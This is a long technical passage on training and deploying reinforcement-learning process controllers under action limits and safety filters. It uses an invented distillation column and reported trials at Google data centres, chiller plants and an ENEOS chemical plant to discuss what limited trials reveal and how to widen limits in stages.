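With a safety filter, which action to store depends on the learning method. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's actions, have to store the demanded action. If the policy demands 123 °C and the filter lowers it to 120.5 °C, storing 120.5 °C would attribute the filter's action to the policy. Off-policy methods can learn from actions from any source, so they can also store the filter's action and treat it as an expert's.

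### Robots with a different move limit on each joint

Liao and colleagues tested DD-SRad on four standard simulated robots: Ant (8 joints), HalfCheetah (6), Hopper (3) and Humanoid (17). Under the tight limits, each joint of the first three robots could change its command by at most 0.2 or 0.5 per step, depending on the joint. Under the wide limits, every joint could change its command by up to 1.0 per step. They trained each method with two common off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, for 1.5 to 2 million steps, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

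One of the comparison methods, Post(QP), clips each joint's move after the policy has chosen it, but trains the critic on the unclipped moves. Because the limits still act throughout training, its scores do not show how a policy trained wholly without limits would perform.

The mean scores with SAC were:

| Robot | DD-SRad, wide limits | Post(QP), wide limits | DD-SRad, tight limits | Post(QP), tight limits |
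|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,199 | 2,437 | 3,112 | 1,517 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,925 | 5,582 | 4,290 | 1,798 |
| Hopper | 2,764 | 2,037 | 2,610 | 1,278 |
| Humanoid | 5,384 | 5,163 | 5,620 | 5,191 |

The HalfCheetah results are the clearest evidence that handling the limit badly in training hurts performance. Post(QP) and DD-SRad had similar scores under wide limits, but under tight limits Post(QP) lost 68% of its score and DD-SRad lost 28%. On Ant, Post(QP) already scored far below DD-SRad under wide limits, so the tight limits explain only part of the gap.

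The small gap on Humanoid is probably weak evidence about the effect of tight limits, because 12 of the 17 joints had more freedom under the "tight" setting than under the "wide" one. The tight setting allowed 0.8 on six joints, 0.5 on six and 0.2 on five, while the wide setting allowed 0.4 on all of them.

With TD3, DD-SRad also beat Post(QP) on all four robots under tight limits, by 4,260 to 1,998 on Ant and 4,329 to 1,484 on HalfCheetah. DD-SRad scored clearly higher on Ant and HalfCheetah under wide limits than under tight ones, although Liao and colleagues say that it matches an unconstrained policy.

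They also report that Post(QP) tended to stay at the boundary, as one would expect if the critic's estimate is flat there. With SAC, Post(QP) used 65% of the permitted movement on Ant and 77% on HalfCheetah, compared with 49% and 63% for DD-SRad. On Hopper and Humanoid, however, it used less than DD-SRad.

Adding a penalty may be enough to close much of the gap. BoxPre+, another method in the comparison, uses the same clip. Liao and colleagues describe its critic as aware of the clip, but according to their list of settings, it too trains on unclipped demands, with an added penalty. If the list is right, the penalty alone closed about 80% of the gap on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and 30% on Ant.

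The choice of squashing function mattered less. Trained with SAC, a version of DD-SRad that used tanh scored 2 to 13% lower, and on Ant that difference was only half the standard deviation across DD-SRad's own runs. On Ant under tight limits, a weight of 0.01 on the $z^2$ penalty worked best. A weight of 1 limited the robot to about 20% of its permitted movement, and a weight of 0.0001 gave the worst score.

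A method that confined all the joints' moves to one sphere, sized to the joint with the tightest limit, did badly, scoring 1,448 on Ant and 2,742 on Humanoid. Engineers could make the same mistake with MVs that have different move limits. If one MV may move by up to 0.5 in either direction and another by up to 2, a circle of radius 0.5 covers only about 20% of the permitted combinations.

Liao and colleagues then simulated two commercial humanoid robots, with move limits taken from the makers' specifications. On rough ground, robots trained with DD-SRad fell in 49% of episodes, and those trained with Post(QP) fell in 88%. On flat ground, robots trained with either method almost never fell and followed speed commands equally well, although DD-SRad still scored higher.

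All of these are simulations of robots, which respond far faster than a column. The flat slope beyond a clip would arise in a plant simulation too, but the size of these gaps doesn't show how much it would matter there. DD-SRad also has the advantage of needing no optimisation at each step, but this hardly matters in a plant, where a supervisory controller has five minutes to run one.

### Meeting the filter in training or at deployment

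Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared policies trained with a safety filter to policies that had the filter added only at deployment. A small simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, inside a region 5% smaller than the figure. The filter used a model to predict whether each action could lead to a violation and, if so, replaced it with the nearest safe one. The filter-trained policies also received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction and started every episode from a state the filter had certified as safe. Each method had five training runs and 100 test starts, and the highest possible score was 250.

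A policy trained without the filter or any penalty scored 222 when run without the filter and 200 with it. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214 when run with it. During training, the filter cut violations from 83% of steps to 0.2%, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

The policies that were given the filter only after training were also jerkier, because they kept outputting forbidden actions that the filter then blocked, an effect Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call chattering. By their measure, the unpenalised policy changed its inputs about twice as fast as the best policy trained with the filter.

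Training with a penalty on constraint violations, without the filter, gave much of the same benefit. The best policy trained this way scored 210 when the filter was added. On a real drone, over five flights each, the best filter-trained policy scored 316 out of 375, a policy trained with a violation penalty scored 312, and one trained with neither scored 264. Most of the loss from adding the filter after training therefore came from policies whose training had not discouraged constraint violations.

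Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found a larger effect in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues trained one set of policies with a safety filter in the simulation. Four other sets trained without the filter, and their training discouraged violations through penalties, violation budgets or ending the episode early. They then tested these four sets with and without the filter.

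The filter-trained policies won 76.5% of their games. Adding the filter to the other policies at deployment made them safer, by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7 points, and none won more than 54%. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four by 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filter repeatedly interrupting policies that keep proposing unsafe actions.

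Hesitation does much more harm in a robot game than in a distillation column, because an opponent exploits every interruption. The results also concern filters that protect the robot's state, not simple clamps on its actions. But they show that a limiter can make a policy safe without making it good at its task.

### When filtering need not cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a policy that is optimal in the filtered simulation does as well as the best policy that never breaks the constraints, provided it then runs through the same filter. Under those conditions, a filter in the training loop does not permanently hold the policy back, which is a common worry.

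The proof relies on the fact that a perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged. Any safe policy therefore performs the same with the filter as without it, so the best filtered policy is at least as good as the best safe one. It cannot be better, because the filter outputs only safe actions, which makes every filtered policy a safe policy.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- The filter is perfect. It blocks an action only if that action would take the system to a state from which safety is no longer certain.
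- The filter and the system do not change over time.
- Every training episode starts in a safe state.
- Rewards are bounded.

For range and move limits alone, the clip formula meets the first condition, as long as some permitted value exists. It changes only the demands that break a limit. Training the column's policy with the clip in place therefore sacrifices no performance compared with the best policy *under the same limits*, though the trained policy can still perform much worse than one with wider limits.

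The result also describes only the best possible policy, which training may not find. Post(QP) and DD-SRad permitted practically the same moves at every step, but one scored less than half as much as the other on HalfCheetah.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, using five seeds for each method. One filter simulated each action to check that the car could still stop safely afterwards, and it allowed no violations. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some, though fewer than training without a filter. On both tasks, the filtered policies ended up at least as good as the unfiltered ones. On the task where a fast car easily hits the wall, training with the simulating filter was also much quicker because the car lost less time to crashes.

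The proof assumes that the filter never changes, but engineers running a plant trial intend to widen the limits. Once they do, the proof no longer applies to a policy trained under the old limits.

### Policies that come to depend on their limits

In the drone experiments, the policy trained with the filter and the weakest penalty on corrections became so dependent on the filter that it could not fly the drone without it. It had learned to control the drone and filter as one system, and its score fell from 212.6 to 11.2 when the filter was removed.

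Stronger penalties reduced the dependence:

| Penalty weight | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At a weight of 10, the average loss disappeared, although the unfiltered scores still varied widely and every policy broke the constraints without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that a policy's dependence on the filter does not matter if the filter always stays in place. That is fair for a drone with fixed constraints, but less so for a plant, where each widening of the limits deliberately removes part of the limiter.

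Widening the limit affects a trained policy differently depending on how engineers built the limit in. Suppose engineers trained the column's policy with a move limit of 0.5 °C and then raised the limit to 2 °C.

If training clipped the demands, the policy may have learned to demand 128 °C whenever the column is slightly cold. This was harmless in training, because the limiter cut each demand to a step of 0.5 °C and the policy could reverse it five minutes later. Under the new limit, the same demand moves the setpoint four times as far before the policy gets any feedback.

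If the policy outputs a fraction of the permitted move, as in DD-SRad, raising the limit fourfold makes every move four times as large, even small ones, so a 0.25 °C move becomes 1 °C. This multiplies the controller's gain by four, which could make a stable loop oscillate. Engineers can avoid this by keeping $R$ at a fixed design value, such as the widest move limit they expect to allow, and clipping the result to the current limit. Training should then use the same fixed $R$ and clipping, which brings back the flat slope beyond the clip.

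If training penalised the gap between demanded and applied actions, the policy has learned to demand only moves that the limit allowed. It may keep making steps of 0.5 °C under the new limit. This is the safest of the three outcomes, but engineers who widen the limit to save more steam may see no improvement.

Penalties on movement are also hard to set. In the flight-control study, the penalty's weight rises whenever the command changes by more than a threshold, and falls when it changes by less. The designers tried three rates for adjusting the weight in one of the two networks, and tested the controllers in simulation on an aircraft whose aerodynamics differed from those in training. The average tracking error was 0.28° with a rate of 0.00448, but 0.05° with a rate of 0.0045. The penalty on the less accurate controller had kept growing until its responses became sluggish. Adding the smoothing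 filter during training to a third controller, which had the mildest penalty, roughly halved its error, from 0.15° to 0.08°. Adding a filter after training is riskier. In earlier work on a quadrotor, cited in the study, this could cause oscillations that did not die out.

Engineers could also train a new policy for each new set of limits. This removes the dependence, but the plant then gets a new controller each time they widen the limits, and the old controller's record of good operation is weaker evidence of how the new one will perform.

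### Giving the policy its current limits

Another option is to make the limits an input and vary them during training, as with the availability flags for missing MVs. This closes the gap in Oh and colleagues' proof, because when the current limits are part of the state, the clipping rule stays fixed even if the limits change.

The two-MV example from the section on MPC shows how much a policy gains from having its limits as an input. The best second move was 0.67 with the first MV free and 1.5 with its move capped at 0.5. A policy that trains on both cases equally often but does not receive the cap as an input does best with a second move of 1.19. The control objective is then 12% above its minimum when the first MV is free and 4% above it when the cap applies. This loss is modest, so the extra input may not be worth adding for a single small change in limits. It is more worthwhile when engineers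 plan to widen the limits several times, or when operators change them from day to day.

For the column, the inputs would be the last applied setpoint, its distance from each end of the range, and the move limit. The limits used in training should vary from tighter than those of the first trial to the full range of 112 to 128 °C. Some episodes should change the limits partway through, because they will also change while the column is running. In a few episodes, the new range should exclude the present setpoint, so that training covers the gradual return described earlier. Training should also include the long spells at a limit discussed earlier.

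There is little direct evidence on how well this works, because each policy in the experiments above trained under one fixed set of limits. Engineers would have to test it themselves, for example by leaving some combinations of limits out of training and checking the policy on those. They can also take recorded plant states, change only the limit inputs, and plot the policy's demand. If the demand jumps when the move limit goes from 1.0 to 1.1 °C, something is wrong.

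Typing a move limit of 20 °C instead of 2.0 °C would normally only loosen the clamp. When the limit is an input to the policy, the mistake also changes the policy's output, and the mistyped value may be far outside the training range. The software should therefore reject any limit outside that range and give the policy the same limits that the clamp uses.

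## What a tightly limited trial shows and what it hides

Engineers usually use the record of a tightly limited trial to decide whether to give a controller more authority. The limits that keep the trial safe also remove information from its record, and a longer trial does not always recover it.

### Different policies with the same record

Suppose the invented column receives a cold feed while its setpoint is capped at 122 °C. Policy A outputs 122.5 °C, and policy B, whose output is unbounded, outputs 135 °C. The applied setpoint is 122 °C in both cases, so the column returns the same measurements at the next update. As long as both policies keep outputting more than 122 °C, an engineer who has only the applied setpoints and the measurements cannot tell A from B, however long the trial runs.

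More generally, take two policies without memory that start from the same plant state and meet the same disturbances. They leave identical records if

$$\text{clip}\big(\pi_A(x)\big)=\text{clip}\big(\pi_B(x)\big)\quad\text{for every state }x\text{ that the trial visits}$$

where clip stands for all the limits together. The two policies can differ by any amount above the ceiling, and in any way at all in states that the trial never visits.

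A move limit that binds at every update hides even more. The applied setpoint then moves up or down by 0.5 °C each time, so a full day's record shows only whether each of 288 demands was above or below the last applied value. When no limit binds, the applied setpoint is the one the policy demanded, so the share of time at a limit gives a first idea of how much of the policy's behaviour the trial hides.

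Wang (2026) reports an extreme case in *Who Earns the Safety?*, which tested heating controllers in simulated buildings. Each controller's actions passed through a safety filter and then a guard that kept them close to actions already logged as safe. In one of the three test buildings, every controller in the comparison produced the same trajectory under the guard, so Wang left that building out of the main results.

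### What a log of demands adds

Logging the policy's demands immediately distinguishes A from B and takes almost no effort. But the policy outputs those demands in states that the clamp helped to produce.

Suppose the cold feed would lower a second temperature, near the top of the column, by 6 °C if the setpoint stayed at 120 °C. Each degree added to the setpoint eventually raises that temperature by 1 °C, and the policy's demand is 120 °C plus one degree per degree of error. With the setpoint clamped at its ceiling of 122 °C, an error of 4 °C remains, so the logged demand stays at 124 °C. Without the clamp, the setpoint would settle at 123 °C, with an error of 3 °C and a demand equal to the setpoint. The logged demand overstates how far the policy would raise the setpoint, because the clamp keeps the error larger than it would otherwise be.

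A log can also understate the difference between two policies. Both could make the same demands throughout the log, yet one might stop at 123 °C while the other climbs to the top of its range when it meets a hotter column. The trial's setpoint never went above 122 °C, so its log contains no demands made at higher setpoints.

Wang measured how much the filter and the guard changed each controller's actions, and how far its raw actions would have broken the temperature limits. One neural-network policy scored lowest of the seven controllers on both measures. When Wang switched off the guard and left the filter on, the same policy drove the simulated equipment into physically absurd combinations. Its energy use reached 2.6 million kWh, compared with an average of 586 kWh with the guard on. Its training had rewarded low energy use as predicted by a learned model, and without the guard the policy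 took actions for which that model's predictions were wrong.

A tight trial can hide the size of the policy's demands, its behaviour in states that the limits kept the plant away from, and the plant's response to large moves. A log recovers only the size of the demands. Even if engineers understood the policy completely, they still wouldn't know how the plant responds to large moves. Suppose raising the setpoint lowers the impurity in the column's product by 0.4 percentage points per degree, minus a small term that grows with the cube of the move. For a 2 °C move, this term is 0.04 points, which ordinary noise could hide. For an 8 °C move, it is 64 times as large, or 2.56 points, so the impurity falls by 0.64 points instead of the 3.2 that a straight line predicts.

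Statistical methods cannot use the trial's own data to show how the controller would perform outside the trial's limits. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from another policy's log, often by giving more weight to the logged actions that the new policy would choose more often. This works only if the log contains those actions. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that where the log lacks them, the data hold no information about their results. Most plant controllers have no randomness, so they take only one action in a given state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats logs from such policies as the extreme case of this problem.

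### What a tight trial does establish

Clipping limits the size of a requested move but doesn't change its direction. If someone has reversed a sign in the code or swapped two measurements, the policy heats the column when it should cool it, and the error grows after each move. With only 2 °C of range either way, the mistake does little harm before someone notices it.

A tight trial can also measure the plant's response to small moves, given enough time. Suppose a 1 °C change in setpoint shifts the impurity by 0.4 points, and single readings have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With 50 independent readings at each of two setpoints 1 °C apart, the standard error of the difference is 0.08 points, a fifth of the effect. For linear processes, *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that the process can be identified while a controller is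 running if the test signal varies enough. But the setpoint does have to vary, because a policy that holds it at 122 °C for a week produces almost no evidence about what another degree would do.

The trial also shows whether the column settles or cycles after ordinary changes in feed and weather, and it exposes faults in communications and handover. Faults in the data may be the most common finding. In their cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found missing measurements, stuck sensors, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. They compiled the problems from the first site into a checklist, which made the second site much quicker to prepare.

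### The DeepMind and Trane trials

Those trials are among the best-documented cases of a learned controller running real equipment under limits. One took place at a university plant that cools several campus buildings, and the other at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, in the season between cooler and warmer weather, and the learned controller alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controls. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

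The energy savings of about 9% and 13% are relative to a fairly strong baseline, because engineers had retuned the rule-based controls while preparing for the trials. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. Near full capacity, any controller has few choices because of the equipment's limits.

The team had no accurate simulator, only less than a year of logs from the rule-based controls. Those controls had kept many setpoints constant, and the neural networks trained on the logs learned to predict energy use from the plant's state while ignoring the actions. Their prediction error still looked good. The team found the problem by changing one action at a time, for example moving a chiller setpoint by 0.5 °F, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They partly fixed it by training only on data from the learned controller, although there was about ten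 times less of it. That controller deliberately chose a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time. A policy held at a clamp would produce the same kind of uninformative log as the rule-based controls did.

The 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measured conditions also caused problems. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every rule in advance. At some control steps the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so the rule-based controls took over again. Some limits on measured conditions were so tight that both controllers broke them.

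Other constraints did harm that the logs didn't show. The controller searched only among actions that met its action limits, so it never made an excessive demand that could be logged. The team found the barred actions by comparing the controller with the rule-based controls, as described earlier, and relaxed the constraints responsible. This comparison could reveal a barred action only if the rule-based controls had taken it. Engineers can look for others by repeating the search offline with wider limits, though the networks' predictions for those actions may be poor.

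Luo and colleagues also retrained the networks every day and changed the software and constraints during the trials, so the savings cannot be attributed to one fixed policy under one fixed set of limits. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, classifies the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Looking past the clamp

Engineers have four main ways to find out what a clamp is hiding:

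| Method | Size of demands | Behaviour in unvisited states | Plant's response to large moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the limits removed | Yes | Yes, if the simulator is accurate | Only as modelled |
| Replaying logged states | Yes | Only for states in older logs | No |
| Short supervised test of wider limits | Yes | For the states it reaches | Yes, in that day's conditions |
| Mathematical bounds on the output | A guaranteed maximum | Yes, over a chosen region | No |

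Wang used simulation to find the policy with the runaway energy use. A simulated run that goes badly is a good reason to stop, but one that goes well is weaker evidence, because errors in the simulator feed into its later predictions. Rawat describes how these errors can compound. If a model adds an error of 0.1 °C at each five-minute step and existing errors grow by 10% a step, the prediction is off by 8.8 °C after two hours. If existing errors shrink by 10% a step instead, the total never exceeds 1 °C. A reactor that can run away is closer to the first case, and a self-regulating column is closer to the second. Engineers should also check what data the simulator was fitted to, because one fitted only to the tight trial would probably miss the cubic term in the impurity example.

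**Replay** means feeding recorded states to the policy and noting its demands. The most useful records often predate the trial, when operators used the whole range from 112 to 128 °C. Variety in the records also matters. Rawat simulated a shop that sets discounts, where past discounts shape what customers expect. A log of random discounts covered every possible action, yet the best policy spent 75% of its time in conditions that this log almost never reached. When a standard method used the log to rank six candidate policies, it did no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.04 between estimated and true values. With a log of the same size from seven different past policies, the correlation was 0.70. For the column, this suggests that records from different operators, seasons and product grades are more useful than a long record of the column being run one way.

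Replay shows what the policy would demand but not how the plant would respond. Research on self-driving cars has measured this gap. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, replay tests a policy in the states that an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test uses the states that the policy itself reaches. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving models and found no significant correlation between how far a model's planned path was from the recorded one and how well the model drove in simulation. A better replay score, which included collisions and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight models. Even so, one very cautious model fell from third place in replay to fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalised slowness. *LaWanle*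 (2026) notes that a policy copied from human drivers compounds its errors once it leaves the states they visited. A column changes more slowly than traffic and tolerates more error, so the gap between replay and closed-loop results may well be smaller there.

**A supervised test** is the only one of the four that shows how the real plant responds. On the column, engineers could raise the ceiling to 124 °C for four hours while an operator watches, and stop if the pressure drop reaches an agreed value. The test should run on a day when the policy's output is already above 122 °C, since otherwise the wider limit changes nothing. Starting with the policy's outputs disconnected is safer still. An operator moves the setpoint to 124 °C by hand, and the software logs the setpoints the policy would have sent. This tests the plant's response and the policy's behaviour in the new states before the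 policy can control the column there. Either test covers only one feed and one day's weather.

**Bounds on the output** come from analysing the network itself. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes a range for each input and returns guaranteed limits on the output. It encloses each nonlinear step of the network between straight lines, carries these through to the output, and splits the region into smaller pieces where the limits are too loose. For the column, it might prove that the demand never exceeds 124 °C while every measurement stays within its usual range. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that loose limits were a serious problem in early methods of this kind. If the true maximum were 123 °C but the guaranteed maximum were 131 °C, the analysis could not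 show that the demand stays within 124 °C.

Proving which states the *plant* will reach is much harder, because it also requires a model of the plant. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) could prove that a system stays within a region only if it had at most six state variables, whereas the chiller controller used 50 measurements.

Methods that estimate the plant's sensitivity from data instead need particular care after a tight trial. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) certified that a policy setting temperatures in eight simulated zones would keep temperatures that start between 20 and 26 °C within that band, with a margin of 2 °C. They bounded how fast the policy's output and the building's temperatures can change between nearby states,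 then used recorded states to cover the gaps. In a simulated year, however, at least one zone was outside the band 15.4% of the time, so the certificate cannot have covered all of that year's conditions. The method also judges coverage by the distance between recorded states. Data from a tight trial lie close together, so they would appear to give excellent coverage even though they contain no information about the region beyond the clamp.

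### When hidden behaviour matters

There is a good argument that none of this matters while the limits stay in place, since only applied actions reach the plant. If every sequence of actions within the limits is safe, the policy's output can stay at 135 °C without doing harm, and the plant will get the savings measured in the trial. The proof by Oh and colleagues supports this for a perfect filter that stays in use. On the same condition, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept even a policy that depends on its filter.

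This argument is mostly right for permanent limits. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that a filter's corrections can push a robot into states missing from its training data, where its actions become unreliable. But if the limits stay the same, a long enough trial should expose both that kind of failure and windup.

The argument depends on the limits being safe by themselves. Rawat simulated a fishery in which a short-sighted policy called for a catch of 10 units of fish per period. A cap cut this to 1.5, but the stock could sustain a catch of only 1. The policy earned more than the best long-term policy until the stock collapsed, within about 15 periods. In a ten-period trial, it would have looked excellent. The inflow clamp on the small tank in the section on alarm limits has the same weakness, since the tank's level can keep rising while the inflow stays within the clamp.

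The larger problem is that engineers set trial limits intending to widen them later. A good result at 122 °C is evidence about the policy and its clamp together, and raising the ceiling creates a different system. Wu and colleagues consider it critical to their method that the same filter acts in training and in use, and widening the limits breaks that condition.

How much this matters depends on the logged demands. Policy A's demand was 122.5 °C, so a new ceiling of 123 °C will probably stop binding in similar conditions, and engineers can then observe the policy's setpoint without the limit altering it. Policy B's demand was 135 °C, so ceilings of 123, 124 and 125 °C may each bind in turn, and the record from each stage would again show little except the ceiling. For a policy like B, engineers should use simulation and replay before they first raise the ceiling, because the plant's own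 record may not show where the setpoint would level off until it has already reached that temperature.

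## Widening the limits in stages

Google's data centres and a Japanese chemical plant are the two best-known places where a learned controller first advised operators and then took control within set limits. Both companies have published their results but not the limits.

### Google's data-centre controller

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators reviewed and carried out. The operators found this too much work, so the companies let the software act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the direct-control version. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards actions it has little confidence in and checks its choice against constraints that the operators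 wrote. The data centre's own control system then checks the action against a separate set of constraints.

The team kept the controller to a narrow operating regime and accepted smaller savings. Savings in energy per unit of cooling still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from about 12 million to over 80 million examples, and describe wider boundaries as a future step. The comparison is with performance before AI control, not with the old controls running in the same weather, so the season may account for some of the rise.

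Luo and colleagues later adapted the algorithm for their two chiller plants and published the action ranges for one of them. They do not report whether Google widened the boundaries in its data centres, or what happened to the savings if it did. They call Google's controller reinforcement learning, but Rawat declines to count it as such without a public primary source, because it may have been predictive control. The distinction makes little difference to widening the limits, because the software searches for its actions online either way.

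### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

The column at Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while replacing as much steam as possible with waste heat. ENEOS chose this task because PID loops and advanced control had not solved it, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from the controller's supplier, Yokogawa.

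The controller was trained on a simulator. Engineers then ran it on past plant data to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data to see whether veteran operators agreed with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran the valves itself continuously for 35 days, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product.

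The six months of advice tested the policy and the operators together, because a bad recommendation that an operator rejected was never carried out. The 35 days also depended on people leaving the AI running when its actions worried them. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

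After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. The column used 40% less steam than under manual control, and ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. It has now been in routine use for over four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant, but according to the company's later account, a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If the later account is right, the 35 days are evidence about an earlier version.

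Control Global reports that the controller works within "rule-based limits" but does not specify them. The only figure available is that the controller holds the level within 5% of its target. This describes a controlled variable and does not show how far or how fast the valves may move. ENEOS and Yokogawa have not said how often the limits constrain the controller or whether anyone has widened them. The available accounts describe staging only in the move from advice to control.

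### A procedure for the column

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled the fans and water valves on a Google server floor with a model-predictive controller whose model was learned from data. They took each variable's safe range from historical records. Where no records exist, they advise starting with a conservative range and widening it gradually. They also capped the change per 30-second step, because large changes may wear out the hardware.

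The procedure below applies these practices to the invented column. The parts marked "synthesis" are inferred from how the limits work, not taken from a published deployment.

| Step | On the column | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Operators enter the setpoints they accept, and the software logs the rejected ones too | ENEOS; logging rejections is synthesis |
| Set starting limits | 118 to 122 °C, inside the range operators have used, and 0.5 °C per update | Lazic and colleagues |
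| Log | Demanded and applied setpoints, the binding limit, disturbances and operator interventions | Synthesis |
| Decide whether to advance | 30 separate disturbances that used the newest part of the range, no bad event, and a plant response close to the prediction | Synthesis |
| Widen | One limit at a time, by no more than half | Gradual expansion from Lazic and colleagues; the rest is synthesis |
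| Step back | Automatic exit after a serious violation, and a person to switch control back on | Luo and colleagues |
| Sign | The plant's operations manager approves each wider limit | Synthesis |

A bad event here means an alarm that the controller caused, off-specification product, a sustained oscillation, or an operator taking over to prevent one of these. The engineers should write down this definition before the stage starts, because people can usually find a reason afterwards not to count a particular alarm.

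**Which limit first.** If the move limit seldom binds, engineers can widen the range first. If it binds often, a wider range may cause oscillation, because larger swings lag further behind the demand. With the column's move limit, a 60-minute swing that fills the range of 118 to 122 °C lags by 41°, and one that fills 117 to 123 °C lags by 60°. In that case they should first loosen the move limit or make the controller gentler. Loosening the move limit has a cost too. At 1 °C per update, the setpoint goes from 120 to 122 °C in 10 minutes instead of 20, which leaves an operator half the time to notice a mistake. New manipulated variables should generally come last, since each one changes the problem for all the others. (The strongly interacting pairs discussed earlier are the exception.)

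*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to calculate how far to widen the limits. The researchers tested it on a simplified simulation of data-centre cooling. They begin with one action they know to be safe, such as running the fans hard. They then estimate a linear model from data and work out how wrong it could be at a chosen level of confidence. The safe region around the first action includes only actions that keep the plant within its constraints under *every* model in that margin of error. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks and the region grows.

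Suppose the column's pressure drop can rise by 3 kPa before its alarm sounds, after an allowance for feed changes. Each degree added to the temperature setpoint raises the pressure drop by an estimated 1 kPa, give or take 0.5. In the worst case the rise is 1.5 kPa per degree, so the setpoint can go up by 3/1.5 = 2 °C. Four times as much data would halve the error and allow an increase of 3/1.25 = 2.4 °C, while eliminating the error entirely would allow only 3 °C.

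This calculation assumes a straight-line response, but in the earlier example the setpoint's effect on the impurity also included a term proportional to the cube of the move. If measurements at 2 °C from normal could have missed a deviation of 0.2 percentage points from this term, the deviation would reach 0.7 points at 3 °C, 1.6 points at 4 °C and 12.8 points at 8 °C. If the product can tolerate an error of 1 point, 3 °C is an acceptable next stage but 4 °C is not. Engineers should use whichever calculation gives the smaller step. Widening the range by half each time takes it from ±2 °C to ±3, ±4.5, ±6.75 and finally the full ±8 °C.

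Each stage should also include small deliberate moves across the range. Lazic and colleagues ran a server floor with controllers whose models were fitted to different data. Power and water cost the least when the model was fitted to three hours of random moves. The cost was about 7% higher with a model fitted to a week of data from the ordinary controls, and 27% higher with one fitted to three hours of data from a learned controller that made no exploratory moves. Each controller ran for only about a day, but the one fitted to random moves was cheapest in all four combinations of server load and water temperature that they compared.

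In the chiller trials, the rule-based controls took over automatically if the learned controller had no permitted action or broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Either company could also switch the learned controller off, and it resumed only when Trane turned a switch by hand. Combining automatic exit with manual return is worth copying. For a milder problem, such as a product close to its specification limit, the engineers can restore the previous stage's limits and restart the count of disturbances.

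A new version of the policy should also start with tighter limits, because the operating record that justified the wider ones came from the old version. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks daily, so they could not repeat a trial for each new model. They decided whether to deploy each one mainly by its average score on the experts' checks described earlier. ENEOS staff planned to go back to the existing model if a new one performed poorly.

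The supplier provides evidence for a wider limit but does not approve the change. At Yokkaichi, the supplier built the system, and JSR, which owned the plant at the time, evaluated the system's safety. On the column, the control engineer would propose a wider limit, a process engineer would check its distance from the alarm and trip points, and the operations manager would sign the change. An operator on shift can return to the previous limit without anyone's signature.

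### Measuring time at the limits

A controller that spends much of a stage against its limits may deserve more room, or may be the last one that should get it. Four measurements help to tell these apart:

- the share of updates at which a limit binds
- the length of each episode, meaning an unbroken run of such updates
- the excess demand, or how far the demand lies beyond the limit
- which limit binds, and in which direction

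The share of updates at which a limit binds can mislead on its own, because different problems can produce the same figure. Suppose a limit binds at 48 of the column's 288 daily updates, or 17%. These could all fall in a single four-hour episode at the 122 °C ceiling, with a demand of 122.5 °C, which may only reflect a cold afternoon. They could also be 48 separate updates at which the move limit cuts short a demand that keeps jumping between 112 and 128 °C, which looks like a faulty policy.

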